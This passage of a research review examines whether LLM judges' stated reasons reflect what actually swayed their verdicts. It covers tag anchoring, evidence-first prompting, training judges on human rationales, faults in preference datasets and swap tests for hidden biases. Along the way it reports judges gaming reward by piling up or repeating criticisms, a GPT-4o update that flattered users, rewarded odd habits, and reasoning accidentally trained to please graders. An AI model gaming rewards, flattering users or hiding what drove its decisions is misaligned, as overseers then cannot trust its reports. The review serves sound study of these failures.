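The anchoring score counts only increases. With true labels, Gemma's choices of summary 1 rose from 540 to 1,000 and nothing else increased, so its score is 1. Because the score is a ratio, it can be high even when choices have barely shifted, which makes the raw counts more informative. In one case, a shift of 1 percentage point towards the tag and 0.3 points away from it gave a score of 0.77.

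For explanations, they looked at pairs where the verdict had stayed the same. They converted each explanation to an embedding and measured the distance between the versions written with and without tags:

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e_{\text{tag}}, e_{\text{no tag}})}{2}$$

Here $\cos$ is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1. The paper reports distances of about 0.75 to 0.81 as evidence of substantial rewriting. By this formula, those distances imply a cosine of −0.5 or lower. Such a low cosine is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts, so the figures probably do not measure what the formula describes.

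The other measure is the share of explanations whose wording is closer to a description of the favoured tag than to a description of the other tag. It was about 43% for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other judges. Tapwal and colleagues report both sets of results by judge but not by whether the reason or the verdict came first, so the results don't show whether writing the reason first made explanations less responsive to tags.

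### Fixing the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues propose a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference as a remedy. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them, and may not edit the notes afterwards. It then uses only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, adds up the scores to reach a verdict, and justifies the verdict in a sentence that refers to the notes.

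They compared this with the direct verdict and with a prompt that named the same four criteria without fixing any evidence. Each cell gives the range across the five judges, and the counts are out of 1,000.

| | Direct verdict | Named criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, no label | 0 | 710–840 | 824–937 |
| Ties, true label | 0 | 76–215 | 825–925 |
| Ties, flipped label | 0 | 71–210 | 823–923 |
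| Ties, empty badge | 0 | 95–240 | 816–928 |
| Chose summary 1, no label | 460–550 | 97–206 | 34–93 |
| Chose summary 1, true label | 750–1,000 | 660–920 | 39–90 |
| Verdicts changed by later correction | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

Naming the criteria produced many ties when there were no tags, but most of those ties disappeared when tags were present. This is a poor result for rubrics, but it may not be a fair test of reasoning before the verdict. In the paper's description, judges write notes and scores before the verdict, but in its printed prompt the verdict comes first and the explanation follows.

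When the evidence came first, the tags hardly changed the totals. This protocol was also less affected when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. Padding moved at most 2% of verdicts towards the padded summary, compared with 4% to 11% for direct verdicts and 9% to 14% with named criteria. Explanations also changed less, with believable distances of 0.08 to 0.11 for evidence first, 0.14 to 0.18 for direct verdicts and 0.22 to 0.28 with named criteria.

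### Stable verdicts and faithful reasons

Most of the stability comes from ties. A judge that answered "tie" to everything would have done even better on the tests with tags. A tie was usually the right answer on these pairs, so the evidence-first judges deserve some credit for giving it. But they may also have tied because whole-number scores are coarse. If a judge gives both summaries mostly 4s, a slight preference for one doesn't show up in the total.

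A developer would need to know that judges using the protocol still pick a winner when one response is better. Tapwal and colleagues report that judges preferred language-model summaries to the older kind at least 970 times in 1,000, but they don't specify which protocol the judges used, and such a large difference in quality makes the test easy. If evidence-first judges also declared ties on pairs with modest differences, the developer would lose many of the most useful labels.

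Some individual verdicts also changed even though the totals stayed stable. The later correction changed 22% of Gemma's evidence-first verdicts, or 220 in 1,000. With flipped labels, all but 77 of its verdicts were ties. If the correction test used the same pairs, at least 143 ties must have become preferences when only the tags changed.

Even perfect stability would not show that the reasons were faithful. A judge could pass all of these tests by ignoring tags, padding and confident wording, yet favour bulleted lists and give "more complete" as its reason every time. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to cues is necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

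A judge can be swayed by an irrelevant cue and still give a faithful rationale, for example by preferring a summary because of its tag and saying so. Some of Marioriyad and colleagues' judges came close to this when they cited the 2025 date that had swayed them. A developer could find this kind of bias by reading the rationales, and then fix it. Training judges to resist the cues they are tested on improves their labels, but it doesn't make them report the influences that remain.

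When the judge has to quote its evidence before giving a verdict, it can't as easily invent reasons to defend that verdict, but it can still choose quotations that suit a preference it has already formed. In the prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print, the judge can see the tags while it writes its notes, so a tag could slant the notes and, through them, the scores. Hiding the tags until the judge has finished scoring would prevent this, but a developer can't hide a response's length or tone, which could also slant the notes.

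## Does training a judge on human rationales make its reasons truer?

Training a judge on human rationales makes its reasons more like the ones people give and usually makes its verdicts more accurate, but the experiments so far don't show that its reasons become truer. Most compare the judge's stated reasons with an annotator's, and either may leave out what decided the verdict. Some recent methods instead reward a model for naming a factor only when that factor changed its answer. This comes much closer to teaching faithfulness, but the main experiments used questions with fixed answers, not pairs of responses.

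### Matching a judge's reasons to human ones

The most detailed study, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* by Wang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team, turned HelpSteer3's justifications into checklists. GPT-5 split the annotators' comments on each pair into separate reasons that a reader could check against the responses. The researchers kept 1,000 pairs with three to seven reasons each.

A judge being tested lists five reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1, giving 0 to statements too vague to locate a problem. Each reason can count only once, so one broad statement can't earn credit for several human reasons. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers:

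$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|R_h^{(k)}|} \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons for pair $k$, and $s_{ij}$ is the score for matching human reason $i$ with the judge's reason $j$. $\pi$ is the one-to-one matching with the highest total score.

In one example, a user wants ads for something called "Tips", with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and a "count limit 100". The human experts preferred Response B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. Their reasons were very different:

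| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an ad | missed | missed |
| A's ads run over 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |
| **Share recovered** | **0/4 = 0** | **3/4 = 0.75** |

o3-mini praised B for its emojis, for labelling its options, and for announcing that its ads were under 100 characters. It got no credit for the last point because it had not checked the length of either response.

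Wang and colleagues call a right label with a wrong reason "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means a model behaves well during training so it can pursue other goals later. Nothing in this study suggests that o3-mini intended to deceive anyone.

### Nineteen judges

The researchers tested 19 models, and some with similar accuracy differed widely in rationale consistency. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. The best models reached only about 0.4. The study dates from early 2026, so current judges may do better.

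The scores hardly depended on which model did the matching. Model rankings were also similar on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). The measure therefore gives fairly consistent results.

A score of 0.4 is harder to interpret, because a person might not score near 1 either. Each checklist pools the comments of several annotators, who often notice different things. Reasons that match nothing on the checklist also don't affect the score. A judge that gives three of the four human reasons and two others scores 0.75 whether those two are sound or invented.

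### Multiplying the two scores

Wang and colleagues then used the human checklists to train judges. Their reward multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}, \qquad R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|} \sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. The judge gets a higher rationale score by listing the matching reasons first. If it recovers three of four human reasons and puts them at the top, it scores (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If two irrelevant reasons come before them, the score falls to (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36.

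Because the scores are multiplied, the judge earns nothing for a correct verdict without matching reasons, or for an excellent list of reasons followed by the wrong verdict. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also withhold credit for reasons when the verdict is wrong, because they expect a judge to exploit that credit. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues tested giving credit for critiques even after wrong verdicts, and average accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.8%.

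The table compares training on the Qwen team's combined reward with training on verdicts alone. The accuracy figures are for the larger of their two judges, which has 30 billion parameters. The last two rows give the scores of a chatbot trained with each judge.

| | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
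| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Accuracy, RM-Bench | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy, JudgeBench | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Chatbot, Arena Hard v2, difficult prompts | 12.6% | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Chatbot, Arena Hard v2, creative writing | 41.1% | 62.0% | 69.1% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons less like human ones. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The combined reward almost eliminated such reasons, but it raised rationale consistency by only 1.4 points on creative writing, compared with 12 points on HelpSteer3, which supplied the training rationales.

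Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, report a similar pattern. They measured how often a judge gave the right verdict but reasons that didn't match a reference rationale. On HelpSteer3, training a 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone raised this rate from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training that also rewarded matching reasons lowered it to 29.2%. In an 8-billion-parameter judge, verdict-only training hardly changed the rate.

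They also compared a handful of reward models by the quality of the chatbots trained with them. Chatbot quality correlated at 0.95 with how often the reward model got both the verdict and the reason right on HelpSteer3, but at only 0.37 with the reward model's accuracy. This is a good argument for checking a judge's reasons before using it for training. It doesn't show that the reasons were faithful, because a judge that can spot the important difference between two responses will probably also train a better chatbot.

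The reference rationales are also a weak test of whether a judge's reasons are true. For datasets that had only labels, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references after seeing which response had won, so they may be rationalizations. Gemini 3 Pro also decided whether the judges' reasons matched the references. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro itself as a judge, it had the lowest mismatch rates, at 2% to 6%.

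### More human reasons, or truer ones?

o3-mini's zero on the ads doesn't mean that its reasons were unfaithful. It may really have chosen Response B for the emojis and the reassuring label. In that case its rationale was faithful, and a developer would have learned from it that the judge falls for packaging. Under the combined reward, this rationale would earn nothing. Training would push the judge to cite the missing name and the character limit, whether or not the emojis still swayed it, and the developer would lose the warning.

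Human rationales may also be partly confabulated, as the choice blindness experiments suggest. If annotators tend to prefer longer responses but cite accuracy as their reason, a judge can earn the full reward by using length to predict the label and citing accuracy in its rationale, which repeats the annotators' mistake about their own reasons. The Qwen team prompts the judge during training to predict which response human experts will favour, so its list of reasons is partly a prediction of what those experts will write.

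GPT-5's editing makes this problem harder to see. Its instructions were to keep only specific criticisms, drop vague or subjective remarks, and ignore conflicting statements. It could also add details from the evaluation material to make a vague comment concrete. An annotator's honest report of a general good impression would therefore either be missing from the checklist or look like a careful observation.

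The best evidence that the trained reasons affect the verdicts is that verdicts improved on other benchmarks. If a judge has to look for the missing product name to list it, finding it can change the verdict. The larger judge improved most on JudgeBench's coding questions, from 76.2% to 95.2%. Judging code often requires explicit steps, which make written reasoning useful.

But the gain could have come from the training method. It compares eight judgements of the same pair and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight reach the right verdict, a verdict-only reward gives them equal scores and the judge learns nothing from that pair. The combined reward still ranks them by their reasons, so the judge gets more information from the same data. The judge could get better at detecting what matters without its written reasons becoming more faithful.

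Judges can also learn to exploit a reward for matching human reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues first rewarded judges for the share of human criticisms they recovered, and the judges learned to list far too many criticisms. When the reward was changed to also penalize irrelevant criticisms, long training led the judges to keep repeating the same one.

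### Checking the reasons without a human reference

A judge's reasons can also be checked against the responses themselves. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check whether a rationale's claims about the responses are true, whether it covers the important differences, and whether the verdict follows from it. When several judgements of a pair all reach the right verdict, training favours the one with the best rationale. This avoids copying an annotator's confabulations, but it doesn't check what caused the verdict.

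The researchers then edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important point changed. With their training, the share of rationales in which the judge updated its assessment of that point rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. The rationales had become more sensitive to what the responses contained. A true rationale requires this sensitivity, but a judge could describe every edit correctly and still choose by length. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the rationales reflect the judge's real decision process.

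Their results also suggest that reasons can become truer without the judge getting better at reporting them. After training, Llama picked the same response in both orders 74% of the time, up from 61%. Judges rarely give position as a reason, so if position matters less, the reasons they do give are more likely to be the real ones. Training on rationales seems to have contributed to this improvement. Adding comparisons between better and worse rationales to verdict-only training raised the share of RM-Bench pairs that Llama judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%.

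### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

A more direct way to teach faithfulness is to change the input, see whether the answer changes, and reward the model for reporting the result. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation earns a reward only if it mentions that word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation earns the reward only by leaving the word out. In symbols,

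$$r = \mathbf{1}\{M \iff I\}$$

where $I$ is true if the added word changed the answer and $M$ is true if the explanation mentions it. No human rationale is involved, and a model can't win by mentioning everything, because half the training examples contain a word that had no effect.

For inserted words, the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. The researchers also trained models only to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. These models learned to do so, but their explanations still didn't mention the words that mattered. A judge may therefore leave an influence out of its rationale even if it can recognize that influence when asked.

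The new habit transferred poorly to other kinds of influence. Llama, trained on inserted words, reached only 0.18 on hints about what someone else believed, and Qwen showed no such transfer. Cheah and colleagues also measured influence using answers collected before training, so some of the gain may come from models changing their answers to fit the earlier ones.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) worked with larger models, including GPT-OSS-120B, and added cues such as a professor's opinion to the questions they asked. A second model then read the first model's reasoning and predicted what its answer would have been without the cue. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence correctly, and the researchers trained it on the rewrite. This raised the second model's score by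 35 points on a measure that balances detecting real influence against false alarms.

A model trained this way may still defer to the professor, since it is rewarded only for making its deference clear. The improvement didn't extend to cues that argued against an answer. The gain was only 2 points on ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a different entity. The models may have learned to report a familiar kind of cue rather than influences in general.

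Researchers are beginning to apply similar methods to preference models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a separate model to name the features responsible for the difference between two of a reward model's scores. The method strengthens or weakens those features in the text and uses the effect on the score to improve the explanations. Because the explainer describes another model rather than itself, it can be used with ordinary reward models that don't write reasons.

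There is also some evidence that a model can report things about itself that others can't easily guess. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained several models to predict whether editing Qwen3-8B's activations would change its output, and Qwen3-8B was the most accurate. This result meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard that a self-report should be more accurate than an outsider's guess, though only for completing simple factual sentences. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, but cautions that the models may just be learning from the stronger model that produced the training data.

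Researchers could test whether human rationales make a judge's reasons truer by comparing a judge trained on verdicts alone with one trained on verdicts and reasons. For the ads, they would add the name "Tips" to Response A, then separately remove the emojis from Response B, and measure how much each change shifts each judge's probability of choosing B. The judge trained on reasons might cite the missing name more often. If adding the name also affects its verdicts more than the other judge's, and removing the emojis has little effect, the training has made its reasons truer. If removing the emojis affects both judges' verdicts equally, but the judge trained on reasons no longer mentions them, the training has only taught it to imitate an expert's explanations.

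## Which faults in preference data have rationales exposed, and which have they missed?

Rationales have exposed faults where the reason contradicts the label, such as a top score beside a damning critique. They are much less useful when the label and the reason agree but are both wrong. OpenAI has described how user complaints, usage data and word counts led it to two serious faults in its training signals. Neither account mentions anyone reading the reasons for a label.

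### A score of 10 for a useless answer

*UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a public preference dataset annotated by GPT-4 instead of humans. Each prompt has four responses from different language models. GPT-4 rated each response on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and also wrote a critique with an overall score. Most developers used a simplified version with one pair per prompt. As *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, the response with the highest overall score became "chosen", and one of the other three, picked at random, became "rejected".

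In late 2023, staff at the data-annotation company Argilla sorted these pairs by score and found that many of the top-scoring responses were poor. When they displayed GPT-4's critiques beside the scores, they found harsh criticism next to scores of 10. They later traced the problem to about 2,000 records. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives the dataset's size as 64,000 prompts, so the fault affected about 3% of them.

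The cause was a mistake in the stored numbers. In the GitHub thread *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (2023), Argilla developer dvsrepo reports that scores of 1 or less had turned into high scores such as 10, 8 or 7.5. These are 1, 0.8 and 0.75 multiplied by ten, so a program may have mistaken very low scores for fractions. The thread doesn't identify the faulty code, but dvsrepo suggested dividing the scores by ten as one possible fix.

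Using the highest-scoring response as the chosen one made the error worse. Suppose GPT-4 gave four responses 7, 6, 8 and 1. If the 1 became a 10, the worst response was chosen, and the rejected response, whichever of the other three it was, was better. A small random error in one score would often have left the chosen response unchanged.

A second developer, plaguss, looked for the other bad records by running the critiques through a program that rates text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). About 1,800 records had a score of 10 and a critique rated below 0.3, and most of them needed correcting. But the program made mistakes. It gave 0.99 to a critique in which GPT-4 complained that a chatbot had produced no output, perhaps because GPT-4 ended the critique with friendly advice.

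The fault also showed up in the statistics. With a cut-off score of 5, which kept nearly the whole dataset, higher scores went with more positive critiques (a correlation of 0.35). With a cut-off of 9, which left 9,964 records, the correlation reversed to −0.60. A developer could have spotted this without reading the critiques.

Less extreme errors would have been harder to find. When plaguss looked at responses that had scores from 8 up to 10 and extremely negative critiques, most seemed acceptable. GPT-4 also criticized decent answers, so a negative critique of a response that scored 8 was weak evidence of a scoring error.

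### Why the critiques did not have to be faithful

Argilla's staff only had to notice that a critique and its score disagreed, so the critique did not have to give GPT-4's real reason. If GPT-4 had disliked a response for its curt tone but called it inaccurate, the critique would have contradicted a score of 10 just as clearly, because it would still have shown that GPT-4 disliked the response.

This works only if the error comes after the critique. In Wu's choice blindness experiment, annotators saw the wrong response before writing their justifications, and a careful reader could have caught fewer than half of the swaps from those justifications.

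HelpSteer3's rules require each rationale to begin with a set phrase, so a program can check every stored label against the rationale's text.

Argilla rebuilt the pairs by averaging GPT-4's four ratings instead of using the overall score, and the chosen response changed in about half of them. The storage error that the critiques exposed affected only 3% of the records, so it can explain only a small part of those changes. In the rest, the highest-scoring response differed between GPT-4's two sets of scores, or one set had a tie. The critiques did not settle this disagreement, and Argilla left open which scores would work better with the error fixed.

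The company then trained a chatbot, Notus, with the same recipe as Zephyr, a chatbot trained on the original pairs. Notus scored slightly higher on the AlpacaEval benchmark (91.4% against 90.6%) and about the same on MT-Bench (7.30 against 7.34). The comparison can't show how much the storage error had hurt performance, because so many other labels had changed as well.

The critiques also did not reveal a different fault to Argilla. UltraFeedback included prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark for testing finished models, so both chatbots had trained on some of the test questions. Researchers at AllenAI pointed this out after Argilla had trained Notus. The fault lay in the choice of prompts, so GPT-4 could have judged every response to them correctly and explained its scores honestly without exposing it.

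### How OpenAI found the flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is about an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

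OpenAI's automated tests looked good before launch, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive numbers. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

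A thumbs-up normally comes without a reason, and asking users for reasons might not have helped much. A user who enjoyed being flattered could honestly have written "It understood exactly what I meant", which sounds like praise for a good answer. Reasons for individual ratings also couldn't have shown that OpenAI was weighting those ratings too heavily against its other signals.

The testers' unease is the closest thing in this case to a useful rationale, although it was about the finished model, not any label. They also expressed it in the kind of vague, subjective terms that HelpSteer3's rules discourage.

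### How OpenAI found the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that took longer to trace. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so in November 2025 OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI looked into it again only months later, when GPT-5.4 used the words even more.

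A "Nerdy" personality that users could select accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

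These outputs must have differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a swap test. But the reward was the most likely cause, and OpenAI removed it, along with training data that contained the creature words. By then the habit had spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to limit how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins.

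OpenAI's account doesn't cover whether the Nerdy reward came with written reasons. If it did, "playful use of language" would have been an honest reason for a high score, because the personality's instructions called for it. A developer could have read a thousand such rationales and agreed with them all, since a single mention of a goblin does no harm. The problem was how often answers that mentioned goblins scored higher, which a developer could find only by counting them.

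In a third case from 2026, Anthropic reported that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Rewarding a model for its private reasoning could teach it to write reasoning that pleases the grader. If the grader were an LLM judge, a reader might notice the error when a critique quoted that reasoning, but the critique could look normal if the reasoning only made the judge a little more generous.

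### One label for helpfulness and safety

Sometimes the fault is a value judgement built into the whole dataset. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, looked for one in UltraFeedback's simplified labels. It re-scored 500 random pairs with reward models and measured how often they favoured the chosen response:

| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's labels |
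|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general reward model trained without UltraFeedback | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, general score | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety score | 45.2% |

The study concludes that the labels are consistent with one trade-off between helpfulness and safety, and that other reasonable trade-offs would have produced different labels. The two ArmoRM results come from the same model, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gap between them.

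The evidence that the labels go *against* safety is weaker. Most prompts in a random sample probably raise no safety question, so we would expect a safety score to agree with the labels about 50% of the time. With 500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 45.2% agreement runs from about 41% to just under 50%. A sample of risky requests would better test whether the chosen responses were less safe.

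Even faithful critiques could have failed to reveal this trade-off. Safety was not one of GPT-4's four criteria, so if it praised a complete answer to a dangerous question, it could have been giving its real reason. Each critique also covered a single response, so GPT-4 had no occasion to explain why helpfulness in one should outweigh caution in another. Similarly, each LMArena user who voted against a refusal could have given an honest reason, and the harm appeared only across many votes.

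### True reasons that leave the decision unchanged

A developer may also read a true reason, fix the problem it describes, and find the verdict unchanged. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied this situation in systems that apply fixed rules, such as those for welfare benefits.

In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home. Either fact alone bars them. The language model Gemma-4-12B had the rules and the application, but explained the refusal only by the family's assets. That explanation is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse again because of the home.

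Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision, without changing what the person asked for. An explanation passes this test exactly when

$$\Delta \cap R \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } R \in \mathcal{R}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of cited facts that the applicant may change. Each $R$ is a smallest set of facts that is enough to block this request, and $\mathcal{R}$ contains all such sets. For the family, these sets are {assets} and {home}. An explanation that cites only the assets fails because it shares no fact with {home}.

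In six of the seven rule systems tested, citing one correct reason almost never helped when a refusal had several. The seventh was an exception because its reasons shared a fact, so changing that fact removed them all.

Twenty language models wrote explanations for these systems. When a refusal had several reasons, 92% to 99% of the explanations from the strongest commercial models were recourse-valid, compared with 23% to 70% of those from small open models. The commercial models averaged 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons.

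Three LLM judges then rated 2,800 of the explanations from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether the reasons were true and whether changing the facts they named would get the request approved. The table shows how well each rating separated the recourse-valid explanations from the rest, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | Separation, "Are the reasons true?" | Separation, "Would acting on it work?" |
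|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges did badly on the first question mainly because it was the wrong question to ask. An explanation that cites only the family's assets deserves a high mark for truth but is still useless to the judges. Even an exact check of whether explanations named a real reason scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The judges were also lenient, since their truth ratings hardly agreed with that check (0.54 to 0.56), so the 84% to 89% shouldn't be read as the share of explanations that were correct.

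These percentages don't carry over to preference labels, because a preference judge usually weighs merits and faults against each other instead of applying fixed thresholds, and because the explainer in this study had not made the decision. The same logic still applies when any one of several faults is enough for a judge to reject a response. Suppose a judge always rejects both invented sources and answers in the wrong language. If a response has both faults and the rationale mentions only the invented source, a developer who removes the source will see the response lose again.

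Asking an LLM judge whether fixing the named fault would have changed the verdict may not be enough to test a rationale. GPT-6 Luna answered that kind of question very well in Arunkumar's experiment, but the decisions there followed exact written rules, and no one has a written copy of the rules that a human annotator or an LLM judge actually follows. When Gemma-4-31B had to explain refusals without seeing the rules, the share of its explanations that were recourse-valid fell from 97% to 58%.

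### Reading 500 records out of 10,000

An invented example shows how much the type of fault matters to someone who audits a dataset by reading. An auditor reads a random 500 of a dataset's 10,000 labels and their rationales. A storage error has turned very low scores into high ones in 3% of the records. Separately, a cue such as a date tag has determined 10% of the verdicts, and the judge mentions it in 2% of those, about the average acknowledgment rate that Marioriyad and colleagues found on creative writing.

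| | Storage error | Hidden cue |
|---|---|---|
| Affected records in the dataset | 300 | 1,000 |
| Affected records in the sample, on average | 15 | 50 |
| Rationales in the sample that reveal the fault, on average | 15 | 1 |
| Chance that the auditor sees no sign of it | less than one in a million | 36% |

The cue affects more than three times as many labels, but the auditor will probably see at most two mentions of it. In the whole dataset, 20 rationales mention the cue, and each has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that the auditor sees none of them is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, or 36%.

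One mention would probably not worry the auditor either, because it would suggest that the cue decides only 1 label in 500, or 0.2%, when it actually decides 10%. The auditor would have to read 7,500 records to expect 15 mentions. Reading all 10,000 would turn up only 20, and the other 980 affected rationales would still look normal.

The 15 contradictions are a best case, which requires GPT-4 or an annotator to have written a plainly negative comment about each bad response and the auditor to compare each comment with its score. If half the comments were too bland to contradict the score, the auditor would still expect to find seven or eight contradictions, enough to prompt a search of the whole dataset.

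### Which faults can a reader see?

The table covers faults in single records first, then faults that belong to the dataset or the training process as a whole.

| Fault | Can reading rationales show it? | What did, or could, reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A program stores a very low score as a high one after the judge has written a critique | Yes, if the critique is clearly negative | Argilla sorted by score and compared the critiques |
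| Someone swaps a label before the annotator explains it | Sometimes; many annotators justify the swapped label or write something generic | Comparing the label with a log of the original choice |
| The annotator or judge gets a fact about a response wrong | Yes, if the rationale includes the mistake and the reader checks it | Checking the claim against the response |
| Several faults each doom a response, and the rationale names one | It shows the named fault but not the others | Fixing the named fault and judging again |
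| A cue such as a date tag sways the judge | Rarely, and least of all on creative writing | Swapping the cue between responses |
| Annotators prefer something the developer doesn't want, such as compliance with toxic requests | Only if the reader also studies the prompts and sees how often it happens | Movva and colleagues' regression across the whole dataset |
| The criteria leave out something important, such as safety | No, because a faithful rationale can leave it out too | Scoring the pairs again with a safety model |
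| A reward for a reasonable style also favours an odd habit | Hardly ever, because each high score looks justified | OpenAI's word counts and comparison of rewards |
| Developers give one reward signal too much weight | No, because the fault isn't in any one label | Testers' unease, then user feedback after launch |
| The training prompts include test questions | No, because the judgements themselves may be sound | AllenAI's researchers found TruthfulQA prompts in the data |

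## How can the stated reasons be tested against the real ones?

Swap tests can reveal cues that an LLM judge's reasons leave out, but in the experiments with tags and notes, researchers had to choose the cues in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models propose the cues instead, and found some that earlier studies had missed.

### Letting a model choose what to test

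Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 applications) or admit a student to a university (1,500 applications), and wrote out their reasoning first. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the inputs into ten groups, take three from each, and ask a language model what in them might sway a biased person. This model doesn't see any of the decisions.
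2. Have a second model write two versions of each input, one with more of the proposed factor and one with less. A third model rejects factors whose edits also change something else.
3. Drop any factor that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its ordinary reasoning, since it is already in the open.
4. Run the tested model on both versions and count how many decisions flip in each direction. Start with about 200 pairs and add more until the answer is clear.
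5. For the pairs that flipped, check whether either piece of reasoning cites the factor. If more than 30% do, the factor counts as stated. If not, and the flips lean clearly one way, the researchers call it an "unverbalized bias".

By "bias" they mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. They found 52 unstated ones, which moved decisions by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. These are some of them:

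| Model and task | Favoured version | Shift (points) | Reasons citing the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Ethnic minority | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal language | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Speaks Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |

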